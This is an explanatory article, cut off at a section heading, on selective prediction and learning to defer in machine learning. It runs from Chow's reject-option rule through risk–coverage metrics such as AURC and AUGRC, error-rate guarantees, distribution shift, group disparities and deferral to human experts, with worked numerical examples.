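# Rewarding AI systems for declining or deferring: selective prediction, abstention and learning to defer

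## The basic choice: answer, decline or hand over (1957 to 1970)

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model leave some cases unanswered, usually those it is most likely to get wrong. Engineers who built character readers worked out the basic theory in the 1950s and called it the reject option. The idea has since reappeared in work on medical classifiers, language models that may reply "I don't know", and software agents that can stop and ask a person. In each setting, somebody has to decide how much a declined case is worth compared with a right answer and a wrong one. Most tests of AI systems count only right answers, so a refusal scores zero, the same as a mistake.

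A model can answer a case, abstain or defer. Abstaining leaves the case unanswered. Deferring passes it to another named decision-maker, usually a human expert, whose answer then counts.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that may decline as having two parts, a predictor that produces an answer and a rejector that determines whether to release it. It gives two reasons for withholding an answer. The case may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap in the available measurements or the model is too simple for the true pattern, and more training data may not help with either problem. Or the case may be novel, unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or someone designed the input to mislead.

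The older literature uses "rejection" for both abstention and deferral, which hides a difference that matters for scoring. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor, who then runs further tests. Suppose the model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. Going by its own confidence alone, it should pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, deferring makes the diagnoses less accurate. The value of a deferral depends on how accurate the person's answer is and how much time it takes.

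### Confidence and calibration

To choose which cases to decline, a system needs a confidence score, a number attached to each answer that is meant to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. The score may be a classifier's class probability or a percentage that a language model writes after its reply.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if 80 of them are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain the idea with a weather forecaster, an example borrowed from the statistician A. P. Dawid. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

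A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which questions to decline. A model that answers 70 questions in 100 correctly and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to pick out the 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, which has a calibration error of zero. A score therefore needs to separate likely errors from other answers as well as be calibrated.

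### Chow's rule

In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957), then at the Burroughs Corporation in Pennsylvania, considered a practical problem with machines that read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal. Worn printing and noise in the device distorted the signal, so a 4 might resemble a 9. One safeguard was to reject a character whenever the second-best match came within a preset fraction of the best. This worked to some extent, but nothing showed that it was the best use of rejections. VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, part of an annotated bibliography, credits the paper with being the first to introduce rejection into classification.

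Chow replaced the preset fraction with a calculation based on penalties. The designer assigns a penalty to every outcome, lowest for a correct reading, higher for a rejection and highest for a misreading. Penalties can differ between misreadings, because taking a 4 for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a 9. For each signal, the machine calculates the expected penalty of every decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest.

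Chow's second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), concentrates on the simpler case in which all errors cost the same. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted the two papers together. Let p be the highest class probability, that is, the probability, given the signal, that the machine's best guess is right. Let a correct reading cost 0, an error 1, and a rejection c, somewhere between 0 and 1. Then:

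- answering costs p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p on average;
- rejecting costs c.

Chow's rule is to reject a case when the highest class probability, p, is below 1 − c, because rejecting then has a lower expected loss (c) than answering (1 − p). If the two losses are equal, either choice will do. Because the rule minimizes expected loss in every case, no other policy using the same signals can have a lower average loss.

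Costs in money fit the same formula after rescaling. The value of c is the cost of a rejection minus that of a correct reading, divided by the cost of an error minus that of a correct reading. If a correct reading costs nothing, a clerk's inspection costs 50 cents and a misread cheque costs 10 dollars, then c = 0.05 and the machine should release only readings that are at least 95% likely to be right. If inspection rises to 2 dollars, c becomes 0.2 and the threshold drops to 80%. With n classes, the best guess always has a probability of at least 1/n, so the machine should answer everything if c is above 1 − 1/n, which is one half for two classes.

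Rejected characters went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", as Chow wrote in 1970. Manual inspection would now be called deferral, but the formula gives it a fixed penalty, as though the clerk were equally reliable on every character. Madras and colleagues prove that this is the special case of deferral in which the other decision-maker's expected loss is constant. When that loss varies, the penalty must vary with it. If the expert errs on a particular case with probability e, and the expert's time adds a loss of h, the expected loss from deferring is e + h. The system should then defer when 1 − p > e + h.

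The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the flat penalty for rejecting is c = 0.2 and the penalty for using the doctor's time is h = 0.05. On an unusual lesion the model is 70% sure, so its expected loss from answering is 0.3 and Chow's rule rejects. But if the doctor is wrong on 40% of such lesions, the expected loss from deferring is 0.45, so the model should answer. On a common lesion the model is 90% sure, so its expected loss from answering is 0.1 and Chow's rule accepts its answer. If the doctor is wrong on only 2% of these lesions, deferring reduces the expected loss to 0.07, so the model should defer despite its high confidence.

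### The error–reject trade-off

Removing one error usually takes more than one rejection, because a machine that rejects doubtful characters also rejects many it would have read correctly. When c = 0.1, for example, a case right at the threshold has a 90% chance of being read correctly. Rejecting 100 such cases removes about 10 errors and about 90 correct readings.

Chow's 1970 paper shows that when the error rate is plotted against the reject rate as c varies, the slope of the curve at each point is −c. The first rejections avoid the most errors per rejection, because those readings are about as likely to be wrong as right. As the confidence threshold rises, the machine rejects more correct readings for every error it avoids. The error rate never exceeds c, because the machine releases a reading only if its chance of being wrong is at most c.

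One of the paper's examples has two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. With the centres two standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give these values:

| Cost of rejection c | Reject when p is below | Cases rejected | Errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 52.1% | 1.8% |
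| 0.05 | 0.95 | 67.5% | 0.7% |

Rejecting the first quarter or so of the cases removes nearly ten percentage points of error. Rejecting about as many again removes a little over four. To get below 1% the machine has to turn away two cases in three, which would be hard to justify unless errors were very expensive. (Chow counts errors as a share of all cases; the later risk–coverage curves count them among answered cases only, where the 1.8% in the third row becomes 3.7%.)

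The trade-off has a less obvious consequence. The error rate follows from the reject rates alone, without anyone checking a single answer. Write R(u) for the share of cases the machine rejects when rejection costs u. As u rises by a small step, the machine begins to accept a thin slice of new cases, and each case in that slice has an error probability of about u. Adding up the slices from 0 to c, each weighted by its error probability, gives the total error:

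E(c) = −∫ u dR(u), with u running from 0 to c.

The minus sign is there because R falls as u rises. Chow saw a practical use for the equation, because a machine can count its own rejections, while finding a misread character generally takes a human inspector.

### The rule as exam marking

Students meet the same decision on tests that deduct marks for wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty. A student whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

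p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays only when p exceeds

t = L/(1 + L).

The threshold t is the confidence at which answering and leaving a blank have the same expected score. It equals Chow's threshold, 1 − c, where c is the loss for declining on a scale where a wrong answer loses 1. Compared with a correct answer, a blank loses 1 mark and a wrong answer loses 1 + L, so c = 1/(1 + L) and 1 − c = L/(1 + L) = t. Kalai and colleagues, who cite Chow's 1970 paper as the classic approach, use penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers by language models. The last three columns below give the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence; a blank always scores 0.

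| Penalty L | Break-even confidence t | Answering at 60% | Answering at 80% | Answering at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A student who is 80% sure of an answer should give it if a mistake loses three marks, but leave the question blank if a mistake loses nine. When the penalty L is 1, the total is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, which some developers now report as the "net score".

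The first row is plain accuracy. With no penalty, the expected score for answering is p, which is never negative, so leaving a question blank is never better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that abstaining is strictly worse than the best guess on any test that marks answers right or wrong and gives abstentions nothing. Whatever the test-taker believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average. A penalty of one third of a mark would cancel that advantage exactly, since it puts the break-even confidence at 25%.

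An examiner can get the same behaviour without negative marks by giving credit for blanks. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a blank t. With t = 0.75, a student should answer only when more than 75% sure, just as with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. The totals differ, but both schemes rank any set of papers in the same order.

### Known costs and trustworthy probabilities

Chow's rule requires a known penalty for rejecting a case, which nobody can supply in some applications. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point to cases where errors and rejections are measured in different units, so there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. A designer can instead fix the share of cases the machine may reject and minimize errors within that limit, a problem Chow solved in 1957. Franc and colleagues show that limiting errors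 among the answered cases, or setting a minimum share of cases to answer, leads to the same form of policy, with a cut-off on expected loss. The designer then doesn't have to specify a rejection penalty, but someone still has to choose the target.

The difficulty is greater for a general-purpose language model because the harm from a mistake varies from one question to the next. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry, and no single L suits both. They propose an open rubric, which states the scoring in the question.

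The probabilities are the weaker point, because the rule can lead to bad decisions when they are wrong, even though its arithmetic is sound. The overconfident model described earlier gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, but only 60 are right. If each wrong answer loses 3 marks (L = 3), the break-even confidence is 75%, so the model answers every question. Based on its stated confidence, it should gain 80 − 3 × 20 = 20 marks. It actually scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60, which is worse than the zero it would have scored by declining every question.

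Such faults are normal, since in practice designers have to estimate the probabilities from data. Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Estimation errors also affect the label-free error estimate. In a 1972 paper that Agrawala also reprints, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tested it on bell-curve data whose parameters they had estimated from samples, and found that it understated the true error. Its accuracy depended on the number of samples per measured variable.

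Chow's rule can also fail to reject a mark that isn't on its fixed list of characters. The class probabilities in the formula add up to 1 over that list, so such a mark still gets a best match, possibly with a high probability. Chow designed the rule for ambiguous inputs, so a system that may also receive unfamiliar ones needs another check.

Chow's rule matters for AI now because developers use benchmark scores to choose among models and training methods, and Kalai and colleagues report that most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". That sets L at 0, so guessing always does at least as well as declining. Anyone who wants a model to decline or hand over doubtful cases has to set a penalty for errors, and the rule converts that penalty into the minimum confidence the model should have before it answers.

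## Measuring a classifier that may decline (from 2010)

Chow's rule requires a penalty for declining, and designers often have no sound way to set one. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, did without the penalty. They described a classifier that may decline by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. They then studied how much coverage a designer must give up to reduce risk. They called the subject selective classification and the exchange the risk–coverage trade-off, and both names are still used.

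### Coverage and selective risk

Let f be the predictor and g the rejector, written as a function that equals 1 for the cases the system answers and 0 for those it declines. On a test of n cases, with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ:

- coverage = (1/n) × Σ g(xᵢ)
- selective risk = Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) g(xᵢ) ÷ Σ g(xᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss for an answer, usually 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Σ sums over all n cases. If a model answers 80 of 100 cases and gets 4 of those answers wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%.

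Neither figure means much alone, since a model can reach a selective risk of zero by answering one easy case and declining the rest. Evaluators therefore gradually lower the confidence threshold, from a level that almost no case meets to one that every case meets, and plot selective risk against coverage to get the risk–coverage curve. With a good confidence score, the curve stays low until coverage is high.

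El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an idealized setting in which every label is correct and the true rule belongs to a known family of rules. In this setting, a classifier can learn from a finite sample never to be wrong when it answers. It keeps every rule in the family that fits all the training examples and answers only where those rules agree. The true rule is one of them, so a unanimous answer is always right. Suppose a component fails above some unknown temperature, and the examples include one that survived at 60 degrees and one that failed at 70. The classifier can safely answer for temperatures up to 60 or from 70 upwards, and it declines in between. More examples narrow the gap. Real data rarely meet these conditions, because two cases that look identical may have different right answers, so a practical classifier has to accept some selective risk.

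### Three ways to ask for the same policy

A designer can set a cost for declining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues call these the cost-based, bounded-improvement and bounded-coverage models, and show that all three lead to a cut-off on expected loss.

In Chow's example of two overlapping bell curves, these requests all produce a machine that answers when it is at least 90% sure:

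| What the designer fixes | What the machine optimizes | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of declining: 0.10 | Lowest total loss | Answer if at least 90% sure |
| Selective risk: at most 3.7% | Highest coverage | Answer if at least 90% sure |
| Coverage: at least 47.9% | Lowest selective risk | Answer if at least 90% sure |

If many cases sit exactly at the cut-off, then to meet a bound exactly the classifier may have to choose at random which of them to answer.

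In the second row, a 3.7% cap on selective risk still allows cases with a 10% chance of error, because the machine also answers many much safer cases that lower the average. A patient whose scan barely passed the threshold has a 10% chance of error, even though the rate across all answered cases is at most 3.7%.

The equivalence also shows that a confidence score only needs to rank cases by expected loss, provided the designer can find the cut-off from data. The scale doesn't matter, so the score could run from 0 to 1 or from −50 to 900.

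### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare methods usually want to summarize the whole curve with one number. In the example below, ten answers are ranked from most to least confident, and the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. Each row lowers the confidence threshold just enough to admit one more answer.

| Coverage | Answer just admitted | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten cases |
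|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | wrong | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 60% | right | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 70% | right | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 90% | right | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 100% | wrong | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective-risk column, which is 0.128. A lower value is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk to expect if somebody picks the target coverage at random, with every level equally likely.

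Whether an AURC of 0.128 is good depends on the number of errors. With three errors in ten, the best possible ordering puts all three at the end, and its AURC is 0.065. A random ordering has an expected selective risk of 0.30 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.30. Excess AURC is the AURC minus that of the best ordering, here 0.128 − 0.065 = 0.063. Some researchers also divide this by the difference between the random and best AURCs, which gives 0.27 here. On this scale, 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one.

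An older measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It equals 17/21, or 0.81, in the example. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, showed how it can mislead when the compared models differ in accuracy. They took an image classifier that was 95.3% accurate on 10,000 test pictures and turned its 300 least confident right answers into wrong ones. The altered model was equal or worse at every threshold, yet its AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%, because the new errors were easy to spot by their low confidence. AURC correctly got worse, by 38%.

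Excess AURC shares AUROC's flaw, as Ding and colleagues also pointed out. If the ninth answer in the table were wrong as well, AURC would rise from 0.128 to 0.149, as it should. But the best possible AURC with four errors is 0.113, so excess AURC would fall from 0.063 to 0.037, making the model look better even though it got another question wrong. A developer who used excess AURC to select models could therefore choose a less accurate one.

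### How much a confident error should count

AURC has its own problem, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. An error raises the selective risk at its own place in the ranking and at every later one, and it raises the risk most near the top, where the risk is averaged over few answers. In the ten-answer example, an error in last place adds 0.010 to AURC, one in fifth place adds 0.085, and one in first place would add 0.293.

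Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the general form of this weighting in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. If G is the share of cases with confidence no higher than a given case's, an error on that case has weight −ln(1 − G). The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the edge of the top 1%, and it grows without limit beyond that. The average weight is 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with each error reweighted by its confidence rank.

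This can reverse a comparison. Consider two models that each answer ten questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the errors | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Model A makes fewer errors and is better at separating them from its right answers, but its AURC is worse because one error happens to be ranked first. Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, where the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking had the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones accounted for most of the harm to its AURC. The researchers found that many of the pictures behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the penalty was partly due to mistakes in the test.

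Their replacement, the last row of the table, is the area under the *generalized* risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC. Generalized risk is the share of all cases, answered or not, that the classifier answers wrongly, which is how Chow counted errors in 1970. AUGRC averages this rate of undetected errors over all coverage levels. The last column of the ten-answer table gives the generalized risk at each level, and the average is 0.10. Under AUGRC, an error's contribution falls in equal steps, from 0.10 in first place to 0.01 in last.

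For large tests AUGRC splits into two parts. With accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The first term is the part of AUGRC due to ranking errors badly, and the second is the part due to making errors at all, which remains even with a perfect ranking. With a = 0.7 and AUROC = 17/21, the terms are 0.040 and 0.045. Their sum, 0.085, is the area under straight lines joining the ten points. The plain average, 0.10, is slightly higher because the test is so short. Improving either accuracy or ranking always lowers AUGRC.

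The choice of metric can affect which confidence measures rank highest. Traub and colleagues scored 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six.

AURC's heavy penalty for confident errors is sometimes appropriate, though. Someone who plans to accept only the three most confident answers in ten should choose Model B, which gets all three right, over Model A, which gets one of them wrong. AUGRC favours Model A because it takes every coverage level into account, including levels this user will never choose. Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk at a fixed coverage is the right figure to give a patient, and they suggest restricting the area to the relevant range when a developer knows it. Once a system's threshold is settled, its coverage and selective risk at that threshold are more informative than either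 area.

### Making a neural network decline

The simplest way to make a trained network selective is to have it decline when its confidence falls below a threshold, which requires no new training. The network's last layer produces a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these numbers is used as the confidence.

Several of the 13 scores that Traub and colleagues compared need extra training or repeated runs of the network, but none of these beat the baseline, the top softmax probability, in every experiment. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results, helped in most settings.

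Treating the classifier's stated probability as accurate is riskier. For answers with 90% to 100% confidence, the unaltered classifier that Ding and colleagues used looked well calibrated, with average confidence and accuracy only about two percentage points apart. But nearly all those answers had a confidence above 98%. Only half of the answers with 90% to 91% confidence were right, yet a designer who followed Chow's arithmetic and set the threshold at 0.9 would release them.

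A classifier can rank its answers well by how likely they are to be correct even when its probabilities are inaccurate. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two small networks to classify 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, and compared the better one with the average of the two. They detected no significant difference in accuracy. Averaging cut AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and raised the coverage attainable without error from 18.3% to 72.8%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

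The error-free coverage is fragile because it depends entirely on the most confident mistake. If all 917 predictions are ranked together, moving one error from the 18% mark to the 73% mark lowers AURC by about 0.0015, which is a large part of the reported gain. But the improvement appeared in all five rounds of the test, so it wasn't due to one image. A more practical worry is that the averaged model missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single model. AURC with an ordinary error count gives a missed abnormality and a false alarm the same weight, although no screening programme would consider them equally bad.

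### Guaranteeing an error rate

If a designer can't trust the probabilities, the threshold has to come from labelled data. The obvious method is to try many thresholds on a held-out set and keep the one with the highest coverage that meets the target. But some thresholds will meet it by luck, and a search for high coverage tends to find them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, built a procedure that allows for luck. It works with any trained network and any confidence score:

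1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, r\*, and the acceptable probability δ that the guarantee turns out to be false.
2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training and sort them by the network's confidence.
3. Try a threshold in the middle of the list. Count the m cases above it and the k errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper limit b for the true error rate. This is the rate at which a sample of m cases would have k errors or fewer with a probability of only δ′, where δ′ is δ divided by the number of thresholds the search may try.
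5. If b is below r\*, lower the threshold to answer more cases; otherwise raise it. Halve the remaining range each time, so that the search needs at most log₂ n steps, rounded up.
6. Of the thresholds whose limit was below r\*, keep the one with the highest coverage.

The true selective risk then exceeds r\* with probability below δ. The fourth step divides δ to account for the repeated attempts, so each threshold has to pass a stricter test than it would alone.

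Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories, using an existing network called VGG-16. They used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and about as many to test it. In the easier version of the task, where an answer counts as right if the true category is among the network's top five, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability (δ = 0.001) while the network still answered almost 60% of the test images.

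Such guarantees require a lot of data. With 25,000 cases, the search tries up to 15 thresholds, so δ′ is about 0.00007. Even if the network makes no errors above some threshold, at least 476 cases must lie above that threshold for the limit to fall below 2%. With 100 such cases and no errors, the procedure can guarantee only that the error rate is below about 9%.

### Training the refusal

Thresholding does not change the network, and an ordinary network learns from every training case, including those it will later decline. *SelectiveNet* (2019), a follow-up by Geifman and El-Yaniv, describes a network that learns to answer and to decline together. It has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head gives the answer. The selection head produces a number g(x) between 0 and 1, and the system answers only if that number is above 0.5. The auxiliary head learns a related prediction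 task and is used only during training.

The designer chooses a target coverage before training starts. The training loss is a weighted sum,

L = α × L(f, g) + (1 − α) × L(h),

where L(f, g) is the selective risk of the first two heads plus a penalty for falling short of the target coverage, and L(h) is the auxiliary head's loss on all the training cases. Without the penalty the selection head could lower the loss by declining nearly everything. The auxiliary head prevents a subtler problem. At a target coverage of 70%, the network could settle early on the easiest 70% of the training set and stop learning from the rest. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the network would then overfit that subset before it had learned basic features.

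The main drawback of SelectiveNet is inflexibility, because a network trained for 70% coverage is optimized for that level alone. If a hospital loses a radiologist and needs 85% coverage, it can quickly change the threshold of an ordinary classifier, but it would have to retrain SelectiveNet to get the full benefit.

### Risk control on hard problems

The 2017 procedure is still in use. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues applied it to mass spectrometry in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026). In mass spectrometry, chemists break molecules into charged fragments and try to identify each molecule from the masses of its fragments. Their system predicts which substructures a molecule contains and uses these predictions to rank up to 256 candidates from chemical databases. Wrong identifications matter in diagnosing metabolic disorders and monitoring for pollutants, so the system sets doubtful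 ones aside as lower-confidence suggestions that an expert can examine.

An ensemble of five networks ranked the right molecule first for only 13% of 17,556 test spectra and in the top 20 for only 48%. The researchers set thresholds on half the spectra, again with δ = 0.001, and measured the results on the other half. For the top-20 task, the system could guarantee a miss rate of at most 50% while keeping up to 87% of the spectra. The observed miss rate stayed below the target for every target they tried.

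At 87% coverage, the system declined 13% of cases for a guaranteed improvement of only about two percentage points, since it missed the right molecule 52% of the time when it declined nothing. When the task was to put the right molecule first, it could meet a target only by declining nearly everything. Jürgens and colleagues attribute this to the task, because when most predictions are wrong, a system with any valid guarantee has to decline most cases.

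They also compared confidence scores on the relative scale, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. When the task was to rank the right molecule first, the top candidate's probability scored 0.37, and a measure of total uncertainty over the candidate ranking scored 0.35. Uncertainty about the predicted substructures scored about 0.92, barely better than chance. A network can predict a molecule's substructures with high confidence and still fail to distinguish the molecule from similar candidates. On the top-20 task, declining the spectra with the most candidates scored 0.39, better than the 0.50 for the top candidate's probability. A confidence score should therefore measure uncertainty about whatever the test counts as an error.

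### When the data change

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assumes that the cases used to set the threshold and the cases the system handles later come from the same source. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would make no difference. If a clinic buys a new scanner or a camera lens gets dirty, the assumption fails and the error rate is no longer guaranteed, but the system keeps answering at the old threshold.

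The benchmark used by Traub and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. It tests each classifier on images like its training images and then on altered ones. The table below gives the AUGRC with the top softmax probability as the confidence score. AUGRC is the percentage of all images that the system would answer wrongly, averaged over coverage levels.

| Dataset and change | Familiar images | Altered images |
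|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue slides), subgroups absent from training | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes), blur and other corruption | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes), blur and other corruption | 5.5% | 18.7% |

On the tissue slides, undetected errors became eleven times as common. Part of that increase would occur even if confidence scores ranked the predictions perfectly, because networks make more errors on unfamiliar images and AUGRC rises with the error rate. But a classifier that can decline is supposed to catch those extra errors, and it missed many of them.

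Results on familiar tissue slides were also a poor guide to which method would do well on altered ones, so a developer could not have relied on them to choose a method for a new hospital. One variant of Deep Gamblers, which trains a network with an extra option to abstain, was nearly the best of the 13 on the familiar slides, with an error of 0.35%, but the worst on the altered slides, at 14.9%. The plain softmax probability had more than twice that variant's error on the familiar slides but much less error on the altered ones.

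The molecule study has a less obvious example of the same weakness. Its candidate lists always include the right molecule, and Jürgens and colleagues name the case in which it is missing as an open problem. In that case every available answer is wrong, as when Chow's machine has to match a stray mark to one of its characters, and the guarantee does not cover how often the system will answer anyway.

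### Unequal gains from declining

A guarantee on selective risk can also hold while some groups have higher error rates, because selective risk is an average. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined five image and text datasets and found that declining uncertain cases raised average accuracy but widened the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model declined more. The effect was strongest where the model relied on a spurious correlation, a feature that goes with the right answer for most of the population but not for everyone.

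Jones and colleagues explain this with margins. A case's margin is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Declining removes the cases with margins near zero, whether positive or negative. In a group for which the model is usually right, most errors have margins near zero, so declining removes them first. If the model is usually wrong about a group, its right answers are the ones with low confidence, so declining removes those and leaves the confident errors.

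A calculation with invented groups shows the size of the effect. The margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model declines every case whose confidence is below 1 on that scale. The majority group makes up 90% of cases.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model answers everything | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy among answered cases after declining | 99.5% | 32% | 96.2% |
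| Coverage after declining | 74% | 33% | 70% |

The model declines three cases in ten and cuts its overall error rate from 10.5% to under 4%, but members of the minority who get an answer are more likely to get a wrong one than before. For symmetric curves of this shape, Jones and colleagues prove that declining more cases raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

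The first figure to check is therefore each group's accuracy when the model answers everything. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of methods for coping with changed data, also treats it as a strong indicator of how far the groups will diverge. Jones and colleagues found that declining worked well for every group once these starting accuracies were about equal. They evened out the accuracies with group distributionally robust optimization, which trains the model to minimize the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. This method requires a group label for each training case, which developers often lack.

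The model would still cover the two groups unequally even if it were equally accurate on both. In the invented example, it answers three-quarters of the majority's cases and a third of the minority's. The minority may be better off if declined cases go to a careful specialist, but it does most of the waiting if they go to the back of a long queue. Jones and colleagues left the harm from abstaining and the fairness of unequal coverage to later work, and none of the metrics above includes either.

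## Training a model to defer to an expert (from 2018)

A risk–coverage curve doesn't measure what happens to a case after the model declines it. In a 2018 conference paper, Madras and colleagues therefore proposed learning to defer, which trains the model to make the whole system accurate, including the expert. The model should hand over the cases where the expert does better, which aren't necessarily the cases where the model is least sure.

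### The system loss and the best rule

Suppose a case x has the right answer y, the model answers f(x) and the expert answers m. As in selective classification, let g(x) be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it hands the case over. The loss on the case is

g(x) × 1[f(x) ≠ y] + (1 − g(x)) × (1[m ≠ y] + h),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and h is a fee for the expert's time, on a scale where an error costs 1. The system loss is the average over all cases. With no fee, it is the share of cases that the model and the expert get wrong between them.

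Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right and a the probability that the expert is right, both given what the model can see. As described with Chow's rule, the system should defer when that has the lower expected loss, which is when

a − h > p.

Mozannar and Sontag proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that this rule gives the lowest possible system loss when there is no fee. The expert may know things the model doesn't, such as a patient's history, so *a* can exceed *p* even when the model uses its own data as well as possible.

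Take 100 cases of three types:

| Type | Cases | Model right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95% | 90% |
| B | 20 | 70% | 95% |
| C | 20 | 60% | 50% |

The possible policies give these results:

| Policy | Cases deferred | Right answers | Model's error rate on the cases it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 0 | 83 | 17.0% |
| Expert answers everything | 100 | 83 | – |
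| Defer below 65% confidence (C) | 20 | 81 | 11.3% |
| Defer below 75% confidence (B and C) | 40 | 86 | 5.0% |
| Defer only B | 20 | 88 | 13.8% |

The model and the expert each get 83 right alone. A 75% confidence threshold raises the total to 86, but deferring only type B gets 88 right and sends the expert half as many cases. No confidence threshold can defer type B without also deferring type C, because the model's confidence is lower on C. A threshold low enough to defer only 20 cases defers type C, and the system then gets fewer right than the model alone.

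Of the two policies that defer 20 cases, the one with the lower selective risk gets seven fewer cases right, so a developer who looked only at selective risk would choose the worse policy. A fee below 0.25 per deferral would not change which policy is best, because each type B deferral avoids 0.25 errors on average.

Madras and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. The decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but was less accurate overall because the researchers flipped 30% of the decision-maker's predictions for defendants below the average age. The system that learned to defer sent more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones to the decision-maker. At every deferral rate, it was more accurate than a system trained to reject cases without regard to the decision-maker, and its best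 versions beat both the model and the decision-maker alone.

### Why developers train on a substitute loss

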